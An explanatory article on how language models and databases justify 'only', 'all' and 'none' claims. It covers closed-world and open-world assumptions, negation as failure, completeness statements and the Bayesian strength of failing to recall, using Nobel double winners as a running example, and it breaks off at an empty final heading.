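# "Only", "all" and "none": how language models claim completeness from incomplete recall

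## What a completeness claim says and why it is hard to support

A completeness claim is a statement that is true only if it leaves out nothing relevant. "This is the only grant open to you", "these are all the side effects" and "no court has ruled on this" are completeness claims. "This grant is open to you" is not one, since it stays true however many other grants exist. The difference matters because someone who is told that a list of three grants is complete has a reason to stop looking for more.

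Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, make completeness claims when answering everyday questions. They usually rely on partial memory of their training text, or on a search that reached only some of the relevant sources. Whether a claim is supported depends on its scope and the speaker's coverage. Scope is the set of things, times and places that a question or statement is about. Coverage is the part of that scope that a source, memory or search includes. If coverage is incomplete, the speaker needs some further reason to think that the missing part contains nothing relevant.

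### What "only", "all" and "none" rule out

Logicians analyze claims with "only", "all" and "none" in the same way, as denials that a counterexample exists. Someone who says "only *a* is F" denies that anything other than *a* is F (and, in ordinary English, takes for granted that *a* itself is). "All F are G" means that no F fails to be G. The forms convert into one another, so "only members may vote" amounts to "all who may vote are members" and to "no non-member may vote".

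| Sentence | Logical form | A counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Only Marie Curie has won two Nobel Prizes | Nobody other than Curie has won two | The chemist Linus Pauling, who won in 1954 and 1962 |
| All winners of two Nobel Prizes are scientists | No winner of two prizes fails to be a scientist | The United Nations refugee agency, if organisations count |
| Nobody has won the physics prize twice | There is no winner of two physics prizes | The physicist John Bardeen, who won in 1956 and 1972 |

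In logical notation, ∃x means "there is an x such that" and ¬ means "not". "Only *a* is F" then becomes ¬∃x (F(x) and x ≠ a), and "all F are G" becomes ¬∃x (F(x) and not G(x)). A list that ends with "and that is all" has the same form as the "only" claim, but with several names instead of one.

A single missed item can refute any of these sentences. "Marie Curie has won two Nobel Prizes" is much less vulnerable because it depends on only two entries in the record, Physics 1903 and Chemistry 1911. Losing every other entry would not weaken its support. "Only Marie Curie has won two" depends on what the record contains about everyone else. A partial search can therefore show that something exists, or refute an "only", by finding one case. But searching half the laureates without finding a case doesn't rule out one in the other half.

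Many completeness claims don't use the words "only", "all" or "none". "The largest" implies that nothing is larger, "the first" that nothing came earlier, and "exactly five" that there is no sixth. *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (Razniewski, Arnaout et al., 2023) gives the example of querying a knowledge base, a structured store of facts such as Wikidata, for the astronomer who discovered the most planets. If Geoffrey Marcy is missing from it, the query may return somebody else, with no sign that the name is wrong. Similarly, a "no" to the question "Does Harvard have a physics department?" could simply result from a missing entry.

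A negative fact can rarely be looked up directly. The true negative statements about any subject are practically endless, as Razniewski and colleagues point out, so a record has room for a few notable ones at most, such as that Stephen Hawking never won the Nobel Prize in Physics. For nearly everyone else who never won it, the evidence is that their name is missing from a list of winners. The strength of that evidence depends on how complete the list is.

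### Precision and recall

A list can include something false, and it can leave out something true. Two standard measures keep these errors apart. Let A be the set of items in an answer and T the set of items that truly belong there. Then

precision = |A ∩ T| / |A|

recall = |A ∩ T| / |T|

where |A ∩ T| is the number of correct items in the answer. Five people have won two Nobel Prizes. An answer that names four of them and nobody else has a precision of 4/4, or 100%, and a recall of 4/5, or 80%. Every name in it is right. If the answer introduces them as "the only four", that claim is still false. An answer with all five names plus Albert Einstein has the opposite fault: its recall is 100% and its precision 5/6, about 83%.

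Razniewski and colleagues define completeness by comparing a real knowledge base with an ideal one, which contains every true statement about the domain. Recall is the share of the ideal knowledge base's answer to a query that the real one also returns. Completeness is the special case in which the two answers are identical and recall equals 1. The claim "these are all of them" is therefore false even at a recall of 99%, which would be excellent for most purposes.

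Some questions have no definitive complete answer to check a list against. Einstein played the violin, but it is unclear whether his walks or his taste for chocolate also count as hobbies, so "these are all of Einstein's hobbies" has no clear truth conditions. Membership of the United Nations is definite enough that a claim to list all the members is either true or false.

Even when the question is definite, a speaker will find recall much harder to check than precision. To check precision, the speaker looks up each name on the list. The denominator of recall, |T|, includes items the speaker never thought of, and checking the listed names won't reveal them. Longer lists are also less likely to be complete. Suppose a speaker remembers each item with a probability of 95%, independently of the others. The speaker then recalls all of a five-item list with probability 0.95⁵, about 77%, and all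 of a fifty-item list with probability 0.95⁵⁰, under 8%. Real omissions are rarely independent, so these numbers are only illustrative, but they show how a speaker can be reliable about individual items and unreliable about "all".

### What a language model has to go on

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every possible next token. The surrounding software uses those probabilities to pick one, appends it to the text and repeats the step. The computation depends on the model's parameters, which are typically billions of numbers. Developers adjust them during training, first so that the model predicts a very large body of text and later so that it gives useful answers. The parameters then stay fixed in ordinary use.

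A model "recalls" a fact by retrieving it from its parameters, which happens when the question and the text so far make the right tokens probable. (Recall, the measure defined above, instead scores the resulting answer.) The parameters contain no table of Nobel laureates that the model could read to the end, and a name that the training text seldom connected with the question may fail to come up. The model produces the word "only" like any other token, and the basic loop has no separate step that compares a list with the world before the word appears. A model can check its list in writing or with a tool, but it has to do so as part of producing the answer.

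Every model also has a training cutoff, the date at which its training text ends. A model with a cutoff in 2021 cannot have learned who won in 2022. Many systems have search tools that help with recent events. The model produces a query, and the software fetches pages and adds their text to the model's input. The answer then depends on the pages the search returned, which may also have gaps. Without a search, the answer comes from the model's parameters and whatever the user has supplied.

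### Who has won two Nobel Prizes?

Someone who asks "who has won two Nobel Prizes?" could want any of several answers. The people who have won twice are Marie Curie (Physics 1903, Chemistry 1911), Linus Pauling (Chemistry 1954, Peace 1962), John Bardeen (Physics 1956 and 1972), Frederick Sanger (Chemistry 1958 and 1980) and K. Barry Sharpless (Chemistry 2001 and 2022). Two organisations have won the Peace Prize more than once: the International Committee of the Red Cross (1917, 1944 and 1963) and the United Nations refugee agency, UNHCR (1954 and 1981).

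| Scope of the question | Complete answer |
|---|---|
| People, any fields | Five: Curie, Pauling, Bardeen, Sanger, Sharpless |
| People, before the 2022 awards | Four: the same without Sharpless |
| People, prizes in different fields | Two: Curie and Pauling |
| People, both prizes in the same field | Three: Bardeen, Sanger, Sharpless |
| People, both prizes unshared | One: Pauling |
| Organisations, at least two prizes | Two: the Red Cross committee and UNHCR |
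| People and organisations, at least two prizes | Seven |
| People and organisations, exactly two prizes | Six, because the Red Cross committee has three |

The official totals can justify the word "complete" in that table without a check of every laureate since 1901. *All Nobel Prizes* (Nobel Prize Outreach, 2026) counts 1,026 awards to people and organisations between 1901 and 2025, including the economics prize. They went to 990 individuals and 28 organisations, which makes 1,018 distinct laureates. The difference, 1,026 − 1,018 = 8, is the number of repeat awards, meaning awards to a laureate who had already won. The five people account for five of these, UNHCR for one and the Red Cross committee for two. These make up all eight, so there can be no further repeat winner through 2025. The argument depends on the totals being right and on the organisation having matched names to laureates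 correctly.

Extending the claim to the present requires checking only the October 2026 winners, because nobody else's total can have changed since 2025. *2026 Nobel Prizes* (Hatton, 2026) lists Karl Deisseroth, Peter Hegemann, Georg Nagel and Francis Halzen as the winners in medicine and physics. *Premios Nobel 2026* (Gutierrez, 2026) adds Henri Kagan and Kenso Soai for chemistry, Anne Carson for literature, Navi Pillay for peace, and Robert E. Hall and Michael Woodford for economics. None of these ten had won before, so the number of people stays at five.

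A completeness claim can become false even when every item it lists remains correct. BBVA OpenMind's *The magnificent four who received the Nobel Prize twice* states that "only four people" had won two prizes "until now". Its four names, Curie, Pauling, Bardeen and Sanger, are correct, and the claim was true from 1980 until October 2022, when Sharpless became the fifth, as Gulf News' *The five scientists who won two Nobel Prizes* records. A reader who sees "until now" today, or a model trained on the sentence, can easily repeat the claim as if it were still true.

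The other slip comes from specialists in this subject. In a footnote to a passage on the facts that knowledge bases leave out, Razniewski and colleagues describe Marie Curie as "one of the two people who ever received two Nobel Prizes". This omits Bardeen, Sanger and Sharpless, who each won twice in the same field. The description is true of prizes in different fields, where Pauling is the other person, and Razniewski and colleagues may well have meant that. But without the words "in different fields", a reader would wrongly conclude that only two people have won two Nobel Prizes.

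### Claiming too much and claiming too little

Over-closure means answering "no" or "that is all" when the evidence does not cover the full scope of the claim. Suppose a model with a 2021 cutoff and no search tool is asked in 2026 how many people have won two Nobel Prizes. If it answers "Only four people ever have", it over-closes. "Four, as of 2021" would have been correct and would have told the user the date from which to check. An over-closed claim can still be true, because over-closure depends on whether the evidence supports the claim. A model that retrieves five names and adds "only" is correct, but it still over-closes if it has no total or complete list to rule out a sixth.

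The opposite error, under-closure, is answering "unknown" when the evidence covers the scope and justifies "no". Suppose a user asks whether any person had won three Nobel Prizes by the end of 2025, and the model has the official totals and the seven repeat winners in its context. Those seven winners account for all eight repeat awards, so no such person exists. Answering "I am not aware of anyone, but there may be cases I have missed" sends the user to look for something the evidence has already excluded. If the model attaches the same caveat to every answer, the user also can't tell when it reflects a real gap. The correct reply is "no", perhaps adding that one organisation, the International Committee of the Red Cross, has won three.

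## Closed-world and open-world reasoning in databases and logic programming

Database researchers had to work out when a "no" answer is justified decades before language models existed. A database usually stores what is true, such as which flights run and which students have enrolled, and omits what is false, yet the correct answer to some queries is "no". In the late 1970s, the computer scientists Raymond Reiter and Keith Clark developed rules for inferring "no" from a missing entry and stated the assumptions behind them.

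### Reiter's closed-world assumption

Someone who finds no entry for an Air Canada flight 103 from Vancouver to Toulouse will conclude that the flight does not connect those cities. Reiter (1977), in *On Closed World Data Bases*, a report that became a book chapter in 1978, turned this habit into a formal rule, the closed-world assumption: if an atomic fact does not follow from the database, add its negation. An atomic fact states one property or relation of named things, such as "*a* teaches B", without any "and", "or", "not" or "if". Write DB ⊬ F for "F does not follow from the database DB". The rule then adds the set

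N = { ¬F : F is an atomic fact and DB ⊬ F }

and the system answers questions from DB and N together.

Reiter's own illustration has four teachers (*a*, *b*, *c*, *d*), three students (A, B, C) and four entries:

| Teacher | Student |
|---|---|
| *a* | A |
| *a* | B |
| *b* | B |
| *c* | C |

Four teachers and three students make twelve possible pairs, of which four are entries, so the rule adds eight negations. The answer to "who does not teach B?" is then *c* and *d*, as expected. Without the rule the answer is an empty list, because the four entries are compatible with *c* and *d* teaching B.

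The database doesn't have to store the negations, which in most domains would far outnumber the facts. Reiter proved that a system can use set operations to work out the closed-world answers from the original facts. For the question about B, it takes all the teachers and removes those who teach B, so {*a*, *b*, *c*, *d*} minus {*a*, *b*} leaves {*c*, *d*}.

The rule depends on what follows from the database, which can include facts that have no entry of their own. In another of Reiter's examples, an inventory contains the general statement that a firm called Foobar supplies all widgets. The inventory has no separate entry for Foobar and widget *w₁*, but the general statement implies that Foobar supplies *w₁*, so the rule does not add the negation of that fact.

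All this "presumes total knowledge about the domain", in Reiter's words. The convention has no way to record "not sure", so if the person filling in the teaching table doesn't know whether *a* teaches C and leaves the pair out, the omission counts as a "no".

It also breaks down when the database contains an unresolved "or". Suppose all that anyone knows is that company A or company B paid a fine. "A paid" does not follow, since it may have been B. "B paid" does not follow either. The closed-world assumption therefore adds both negations, and the result is

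A ∨ B, ¬A, ¬B

which is a contradiction: one of the two paid, and neither did. Either negation would have been harmless alone. A reader of a news report can make the same mistake by answering "no" about each company separately because the report doesn't confirm either payment.

Reiter showed that this cannot happen in a consistent Horn database. In such a database, every statement, once rewritten with "or" and "not", contains at most one part without a "not". Plain facts and rules such as "if *x* is a widget, Foobar supplies *x*" meet this condition, but "A or B paid" does not, because it has two parts without a "not". Ordinary tables are Horn databases, which helps explain why the closed-world assumption works so well for timetables and payrolls.

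### Negation as failure, and where "only" enters

Prolog is a programming language in which a program consists of facts and "if" rules, and running the program means searching for a proof. Here is a program of three lines:

```
won_twice(curie).
won_twice(pauling).
not_twice(X) :- \+ won_twice(X).
```

Names in lower case stand for individuals, and X stands for anyone. The sign `:-` means "if", and `\+` means that the attempt to prove what comes after it fails. So the last line means that X has not won twice if the attempt to prove that X has won twice fails.

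The query `not_twice(einstein)` starts a search for a proof of `won_twice(einstein)`. Einstein matches neither of the first two lines, so the search fails and Prolog returns "yes". That is correct, since Einstein won once. The query `not_twice(bardeen)` follows the same steps and also returns "yes", although John Bardeen won the physics prize twice. The search fails in the same way whether a statement is false or is true but missing from the program.

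This way of reaching a "no" is negation as failure. Clark (1978), in *Negation as Failure*, states the rule as allowing "not P" "if every possible proof of P fails", and explains what a programmer implicitly asserts by using it. The explanation rests on the completed database, now usually called Clark's completion. For the program above it takes three steps:

1. Rewrite each fact as a rule. X has won twice if X = curie; X has won twice if X = pauling.
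2. Merge the rules. X has won twice if X = curie or X = pauling.
3. Replace "if" with "if and only if":

won_twice(X) ↔ (X = curie ∨ X = pauling)

The programmer wrote that Curie and Pauling have won twice. The last step in completing the program adds that only they have, which is a completeness claim. Clark showed that negation as failure yields only negations that follow from the completed program. The wrong answer about Bardeen is therefore a valid deduction from the added claim, which is false.

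The same step applies when a program contains no rule or fact for some property. *5.7 Complete Knowledge Assumption*, a section of David Poole and Alan Mackworth's online textbook at artint.info, shows that the completion then makes the property false. For example, leaving three-time winners out of a program commits its author to the claim that nobody has won three times.

Legal drafters can also write "if" where readers understand "only if". Kowalski, who studied how to write legislation as logic programs, observes that with negation as failure, a programmer needs to write only the "if-half" of a definition. One of his examples is a British provision under which a minister may take away someone's citizenship "if" satisfied of certain things. A program that cannot show that the condition holds concludes that the power does not apply, as though the provision had read "only if".

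Negation as failure can test a named candidate but cannot reliably produce candidates. The query `not_twice(X)`, meant as "who has not won twice?", returns "no" in the program above. Prolog searches for anyone who has won twice and finds Curie, so the negation fails. The Prolog course notes of CLIP Lab describe the same fault in a program about unmarried students, which misses Joe, who is unmarried, because another student is married. A sound procedure has to delay the negation until X stands for a particular person.

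### One more fact can withdraw a "no"

Adding the line `won_twice(bardeen).` to the program changes the answer to `not_twice(bardeen)` from "yes" to "no", because Prolog can now prove that Bardeen won twice. The program's completion also changes, from "only Curie and Pauling won twice" to "only Curie, Pauling and Bardeen won twice".

Ordinary logical deduction is monotonic, which means that whatever follows from a set of premises still follows after someone adds another premise. Negation as failure is non-monotonic, so a new premise can withdraw a conclusion and a later one can restore it. In an example on artint.info, a holiday resort counts as away from the beach unless there is a statement that it is on one. Adding "on the beach" withdraws that conclusion and supports a new one, that guests can swim there. Adding that the beach is in an enclosed bay by a big city withdraws the conclusion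 about swimming, and adding that the city is in British Columbia restores it.

In the Nobel program, every line that supported the wrong answer was true and stayed in the program after the correction, so checking the lines one by one would have found no error.

### Why an unfinished search proves nothing

Negation as failure requires the search for a proof to end. If a program's only rule is `p :- p`, which reads "p if p", Prolog tries to prove p by first proving p, so the search runs forever without succeeding or failing.

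Reiter's closed-world assumption and Clark's completion give different results for the program "p if p". The closed-world assumption adds "not p" because p does not follow from the program. Clark's completion is p ↔ p, which is true whether p is true or false, so neither p nor "not p" follows from it. The textbook on artint.info agrees with Clark that a proof procedure should not conclude "not p" here, even if an outside observer can tell that no proof of p will ever be found, because "not p" does not follow from the completion.

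The disagreement comes from the difference between there being no proof and a search having tried every possible proof and failed. The first is a fact about the whole space of possible proofs, while the second is an event that a program can detect. A program that gives up after ten seconds has established neither, so if it then prints "no", that answer is a result of the time limit.

Rules that use negation in a circle cause a further difficulty. The completion of "*a* if not *b*" and "*b* if not *a*" implies that exactly one of *a* and *b* is true, without determining which. The completion of "*a* if not *a*" is a contradiction. Programs without such circles always have a consistent completion that makes each atomic statement either true or false.

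### Closing the list of individuals and telling names apart

Even under the closed-world assumption, a database needs two more assumptions to support a claim about "all". *Towards a Logical Reconstruction of Database Theory* (Reiter, 1981) lists all three. Domain closure means that the individuals in the database are "all and only the existing individuals". Unique names means that different names stand for different individuals.

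The teaching table shows why domain closure matters. The closed-world assumption adds "*c* does not teach B" and "*d* does not teach B", one negation for each name. It adds nothing about a fifth teacher, *e*, whose name does not appear in the database. "Only *a* and *b* teach B" therefore doesn't follow until someone adds that every teacher is *a*, *b*, *c* or *d*:

∀x (x = a ∨ x = b ∨ x = c ∨ x = d)

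Clark's completion avoids this problem because "if and only if" applies to every X, named or not, but the problem remains for "all". The claim "all the teachers except *d* teach somebody" is true of the four teachers in the table. If there is a fifth teacher, *e*, the completion implies that *e* teaches nobody, which makes the claim false. Supporting the claim therefore requires a complete list of teachers as well as a complete list of who teaches whom.

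Errors can also arise when two names refer to the same thing. Poole and Mackworth's lecture slides *Artificial Intelligence, Lecture 13.4* (2016) use three enrolments: Sam in CS222, Chris in CS222 and Sam in CS873. The conclusion that Chris is not in CS873 follows only if there are no other enrolments, Sam and Chris are different people, and the two codes refer to different courses. If "Sam" and "Chris" were two names for one student, the last enrolment would put Chris in CS873. Similarly, a database that filed one of Marie Curie's prizes under "Maria Skłodowska" would show two people with one prize each, and a search for double winners would miss her.

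Cortés-Calabuig, Denecker and colleagues (2007), in *Approximate Query Answering in Locally Closed Databases*, call imposing both assumptions "drastic", since a database often lacks complete information about which individuals exist. *Towards A More Reasonable Semantic Web* (2024) recommends avoiding the issue by narrowing the claim, which is called bounded quantification. One can say "no flight in this table goes from the USA to Belgium" instead of "there is no flight from the USA to Belgium", which is about all flights anywhere. Anyone can verify the bounded claim by reading the whole table, and its wording makes clear that a claim about all flights would need further support.

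### The open-world rule and its cost

Under the open-world assumption, anything a record neither contains nor implies is unknown. This suits records that nobody has tried to complete. *A Review of Relational Machine Learning for Knowledge Graphs*, a 2015 survey, reports that Freebase, then a large public knowledge base, had no place of birth for 71% of the people in it. Everyone was born somewhere, so those gaps had to be missing data.

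Treating an incomplete record as complete can be dangerous. *A Knowledge Engineering Primer* (2023) gives the example of a small table of foods and their allergens. A closed-world search for gluten-free products returns soy sauce, cream and peanuts, because none of them has a gluten entry. But soy sauce and cream may contain gluten that nobody has entered yet. Under the open-world assumption, the search returns a product only if the record explicitly states that it is gluten-free.

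The drawback of this caution is that the absence of a fact never justifies "no" by itself. A survey by Razniewski and colleagues compares the two assumptions using a small record about Marie Curie. "Was she a Polish citizen?" gets a "yes" under both, because the record lists that citizenship. "Was she an Australian citizen?" gets "no" under the closed-world assumption and "unknown" under the open-world one. A request for Nobel Peace Prize winners who are not US citizens must return an empty list under the open-world assumption, since any winner's record could be missing a US citizenship.

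artint.info's *15.9 Complete Knowledge Assumption* points out that, under the open-world assumption, a list of courses and a list of enrolments never permit the conclusion that a course has no students, because an unlisted enrolment is always possible. If the enrolment list comes from a registrar who requires every student to sign up, "unknown" is plainly the wrong answer for a course with no listed students, and giving it is a case of under-closure.

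An open-world system can still answer "no" if the record contains an explicit negative statement or a rule excludes the fact.

Machine-learning researchers also use "open world" in a different sense, for situations in which a system meets data unlike its training data. Xu (2025), in *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption*, uses the term this way and argues that language models will always make some false generalizations, because past experience can't guarantee correct answers about new situations. Xu distinguishes this usage from the logical closed-world assumption in a footnote. Unfamiliar data and incomplete data are separate problems, and either can occur without the other. A model may have an incomplete list of answers to a question just like thousands in its training data. It may also face an entirely new kind of table that happens to be complete, in which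 case a missing entry does justify "no".

### Declaring part of a record complete

Many databases are complete in some areas and incomplete in others. Under the local closed-world assumption, a missing fact is treated as false in areas that someone has declared complete and as unknown everywhere else.

An early system of this kind was a software agent that carried out tasks on Unix computers. Golden, Etzioni and Weld (1994), in *Omnipotence Without Omniscience*, describe its method. When the agent runs the command `ls -a`, the computer lists all the files in a directory. The agent stores the names in one database and, in another, a note that the list for this directory is complete. To answer a question about a fact, it then proceeds in order:

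1. If the fact is in the first database, return the stored value, true or false.
2. If it isn't, but a completeness note covers it, return false.
3. Otherwise return unknown.

The completeness note is based on evidence, since `ls -a` lists every file. Golden and colleagues distinguish it from a closed-world assumption because the agent has carried out an action that yields closed-world information. The note also lets the agent handle tasks that involve "all". If told to print all the files in a directory, the agent first obtains a complete list and then prints each file on it.

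An agent that has complete information can lose it. Suppose the agent knows the length of every file in a directory. Compressing one file makes its length unknown, so the agent no longer has complete information about lengths. Moving a new file of unknown length into the directory has the same effect. Moving a file out leaves the information complete, since the agent still knows the lengths of the remaining files.

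The notes also save work. Golden and colleagues imagine a search for an Alaska Airlines flight from Seattle to San Francisco under $80. If the airline's system covers all its flights and shows no such fare, contacting travel agents is pointless. Without a note that the airline's information is exhaustive, the software agent would still try every travel agent.

The answers a database can give depend on which part of its data is complete. Cortés-Calabuig and colleagues give the example of a computer science department whose phone book has numbers for members and outside collaborators, but is complete only for members. Bart Delvaux is a member, while Leen Desmet (philosophy) and David Finner (biology) are collaborators. The phone book has entries for Delvaux and Desmet but none for Finner.

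| Question | Closed world | Open world | Local closure for members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is 5985625, the number listed for Delvaux, his? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Is 3962836, which is not listed, Delvaux's? | No | Unknown | No |
| Is 3212445, which is not listed, Desmet's? | No | Unknown | Unknown |
| Does Finner have a phone number? | No | Unknown | Unknown |

Cortés-Calabuig and colleagues call the complete area the database's "window of expertise". Their formal statement for the phone book means that, for every person *x* and number *y*, if *x* is a member of the department and *y* is one of *x*'s numbers, then the pair (*x*, *y*) is in the table. The closed-world assumption is the extreme case in which the window covers everything, and the open-world assumption is the opposite extreme, in which the window is empty.

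For complicated queries, a system can list the certain answers, which hold in every situation compatible with the record and its windows, and the possible answers, which hold in at least one. When the two lists match, the record is enough to answer the query completely. Computing the lists exactly is intractable in general, so Cortés-Calabuig and colleagues propose a fast approximation that may leave out some certain answers and include too many possible ones. Either error treats an answer as unknown when the exact lists would show whether it holds.

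A simpler version declares whole properties complete. *ClosureBench* (Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi, 2026) uses this form to test whether language models follow a stated rule. In one example, a record shows that a software service has passed its unit tests but contains nothing about deployment approval. If the list of approvals is complete, the service has no approval, and if it isn't, the approval status is unknown. The visible facts are the same in both cases, so a model can't determine the right answer from them without knowing whether the list is complete.

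### Guessing completeness from what is there

Declarations of completeness are rare in large knowledge bases, so researchers have looked for rules that infer it from the data. *AMIE* (Galárraga, Teflioudi and colleagues, 2013) introduced the best known of these, the partial completeness assumption. Under this assumption, if the record contains at least one value for a given subject and property, it contains all of them. If it contains none, it may or may not be complete. For example, a record that lists one child for a person implies that the person has no others, but a record that lists no children leaves open whether the person has any.

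Galárraga and colleagues needed the partial completeness assumption for AMIE, their program that searches knowledge bases for general rules, such as "a mother's husband is usually the child's father". Judging a rule requires counterexamples, and a knowledge base with only positive facts has none. If AMIE treated every missing fact as false, it would penalize rules for correctly predicting facts that nobody had entered. Under the assumption, a missing fact that a rule predicts counts as a counterexample only where the knowledge base already has some information.

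One argument for the partial completeness assumption is that editors tend to fill in an important property of an important person completely or not at all. *Machine Knowledge* (2020), a survey of how people build knowledge bases, makes this argument and suggests limiting the assumption to types of people with well-documented lives, perhaps politicians but not artists. It also uses "local closed-world assumption" as another name for partial completeness. Keeping the terms separate is useful because a declaration of completeness by someone who knows the record is much stronger evidence than a pattern in the entries.

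The partial completeness assumption fails on Marie Curie's record in the survey by Razniewski and colleagues. The record lists her Polish citizenship but not her Russian and French ones. Because one citizenship is listed, the list is assumed to be complete, so the answer to "was Curie a French citizen?" is "no", which is wrong. The open-world answer, "unknown", would have been less informative but correct.

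*Predicting Completeness in Knowledge Bases* (2016) treats both the closed-world assumption and partial completeness as "oracles", procedures that predict whether a record is complete for a given subject and property. Partial completeness is more cautious because it never predicts completeness from an empty entry. Other signals, such as a person's fame or a list that has stopped growing, are used in statistical estimates of what is missing, but none of these methods amounts to a declaration that the list is complete.

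### Completeness statements, single values and known totals

A completeness statement is a declaration that a record holds every true item of a stated kind. Razniewski and colleagues define it as correct when the actual record K gives the same answer to a query σ as their ideal, gap-free record Kⁱ:

σ(K) = σ(Kⁱ)

Curie's record lists eight people she advised, among them Marguerite Perey. If a completeness statement covers that list, it follows that she did not advise Louis de Broglie, who isn't on it. Wikipedia already has such a statement for Argentina's Nobel laureates, and the film database IMDb has them for the casts of films.

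Nobody has the ideal record, so nobody can check the equation by comparing the two answers. It needs other support, such as how the record was made. For example, a university's enrolment list is complete if signing up is the only way to become a student.

A list that is complete for one question can be incomplete for a closely related one. Razniewski and colleagues note that a record may be sufficient to reconstruct who has won a Nobel Prize but not how often each person won. If a list names every laureate only once, a reader can use it to check whether Bardeen won but not to find out who won twice.

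The answer to a question that combines several lists can be complete even if some of the lists are not. To list every woman who has won the physics prize, we need a complete list of the winners and the sex of each, but not a complete list of women in physics. Levy's patent *System and method for obtaining complete and correct answers* (1999) describes a general test, in which the answer to a query is complete if inserting the missing records could not change it. Adding outside collaborators to the phone book would not change the list of members' numbers, so that list is complete even though the phone book isn't.

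If a property can have only one value, a single correct entry makes the record complete for that property. Curie had one place of birth, so a record that correctly lists Warsaw justifies answering "no" to "Was she born in Paris?" This inference works only between values that exclude each other, so "Warsaw" rules out "Paris" but not "Europe". The entry must also be correct, and Galárraga and colleagues warn that noisy knowledge bases sometimes contain two birth dates for one person. The same inference applies to properties with a fixed number of values. Everybody has two biological parents, so a record that correctly lists both is complete for that property.

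For most properties the number varies from person to person, but somebody may have published the total. A published total supplies the denominator of recall, and the record is complete when its own count equals that total. The totals in the survey's Curie example give very different results:

| Property | Entries in the record | True total | Recall | Is "no others" justified? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
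| Awards | 2 | 37 | 5.4% | No |
| Citizenships | 1 | 3 | 33.3% | No |
| People she advised | 8 | 8 | 100% | Yes |
| Place of birth | 1 | 1 | 100% | Yes |

Under the partial completeness assumption, all four properties would count as complete, including the awards, where 35 of 37 are missing. The total shows how many awards are missing, but not which ones. A published total is therefore especially useful for deciding whether a list is complete. The official Nobel totals, for example, justified treating the list of seven repeat winners as complete.

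A matching count shows that a record is complete only if its entries are correct. If one of the eight names were wrong, or if one person appeared under two spellings, the record would have eight entries but still be missing someone. The survey by Razniewski and colleagues assumes for simplicity that everything in the record is true, and inferring completeness from a total requires that assumption.

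### When absence justifies "no"

Under all these rules, a fact's absence from a source supports a "no" only if the source is complete for a scope S that contains the question's scope Q (Q ⊆ S).

Suppose the source shows no matching item within Q, but one exists. Because Q lies within S, the item also lies in S. The source is complete for S, so it must contain the item, which contradicts the supposition. This proof assumes that the person searching would recognize the item under whatever name the source uses.

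In completeness without containment, the source has no gaps within its own scope, but the question extends beyond it. This is the easier failure to overlook because the source is authoritative. Alaska Airlines' complete list of its own flights can't show that no airline has a fare under $80. A complete list of Nobel laureates through 2025 can't rule out a new double winner in October 2026.

When Q lies only partly inside S, the evidence supports "no" for the part inside and "unknown" for the rest. For example, someone who does not find the number 3212445 in the department's phone book can say that no member of the department has that number, but that an outside collaborator might.

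## When failing to recall something is evidence against it

Nobody can declare a person's memory or a language model's parameters complete, as a registrar can with an enrolment list. We therefore can't use the test for written records, which is whether the source is complete for a scope that contains the question. People still often answer "no" from memory, and they are often right. For example, someone who can't remember a fire in their house last year can safely say that there wasn't one. They reason that they would know if it had happened, and the strength of that reasoning depends on how likely they would be to remember such an event if it had happened.

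### How much a failure to recall proves

Suppose someone is asked whether a certain novel has been made into a film, and they can't recall one. Three in ten novels of this kind have a film, and this person follows cinema closely enough to recall 95% of those films. Out of 1,000 such novels, 300 have a film, of which the person recalls 285 and misses 15. They also recall no film for the 700 novels that don't have one. That makes 715 novels for which they recall no film, and 15 of those, about 2%, have one.

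The general formula comes from Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. Let p be the probability that the thing exists before the speaker searches memory, and r the probability that the speaker recalls it if it exists. After a failure to recall it, the probability that it exists is

p(1 − r) / (p(1 − r) + 1 − p)

The term p(1 − r) is the chance that the thing exists and the speaker misses it. The term 1 − p is the chance that it doesn't exist, in which case the formula assumes that the speaker recalls nothing.

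With p = 0.3 and r = 0.95, the probability is the 2% above. For a casual filmgoer with r = 0.5, it is 0.15/0.85, or about 18%, which is too high for a flat "no". At r = 0 it stays at 30%, because a speaker who could never have recalled the film learns nothing from not recalling it.

When the prior is high, a substantial probability can remain even if the speaker has a good memory. If the speaker has read that a studio finished shooting the film, p might be 0.8. Even with r = 0.95, the remaining probability is 0.04/0.24, or about 17%, nearly the same as for the casual filmgoer.

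It is optimistic to assume that nobody recalls a film that doesn't exist, especially for language models, which do invent things. But dropping this assumption makes the "no" answers only slightly less reliable. If the speaker wrongly "remembers" a film for one in ten of the novels without one, the 2.1% becomes 2.3%. The "yes" answers become much less reliable, since about one in five of the films the speaker claims to recall doesn't exist.

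### From one item to a whole list

The film enthusiast can be 98% confident about one novel, but the claim "These are all the films of this author's books" needs much more support. If n such films exist and the speaker recalls each one independently with probability r, the list is complete with probability rⁿ. When r is 0.95, the probability of a complete list is 0.66 for eight films and 0.21 for thirty. With thirty films, the speaker misses 1.5 on average, and r would have to be about 0.998 for the list to have a 95% chance of being complete.

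A speaker usually doesn't know n, but can instead consider the books for which no film came to mind. Suppose there are forty, each with the 2.1% chance of having a film calculated above. The probability that none of the forty has a film is 0.979⁴⁰, about 43%. So the claim that the list contains every film is more likely false than true, even though each separate "no" is very likely right.

The average r also overstates how well the speaker recalls obscure items, which are the ones most often missing. If half the films are famous, with r = 0.99, and half are obscure, with r = 0.91, the average is still 0.95, but nine out of ten omissions come from the obscure half. Someone who tests their memory on famous films will overestimate how well they recall the obscure ones.

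Omissions often have a shared cause, and then rⁿ is the wrong formula. Suppose the speaker knows four fields out of five well, with r = 0.99, and the fifth poorly, with r = 0.79. The average is still 0.95, but a list of thirty items from a randomly chosen field is complete with probability 0.59 instead of 0.21, because the omissions are concentrated in one field. In that field the speaker misses about six of the thirty items and produces a complete list less than once in a thousand attempts. Correlation makes complete lists more common overall but incomplete ones worse, so the speaker needs to know whether the question belongs to a field it knows well.

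A second failure to recall something is also weaker evidence if it has the same cause as the first. For the casual filmgoer, a second independent failure to recall the film would lower the probability that it exists from 18% to 10%. But if the first attempt failed because the filmgoer never heard of the film, the second will fail for the same reason, and the probability stays at 18%. Likewise, a language model's repeated failures to recall an event from after its training cutoff add no evidence that the event didn't happen.

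### How people reason from not remembering

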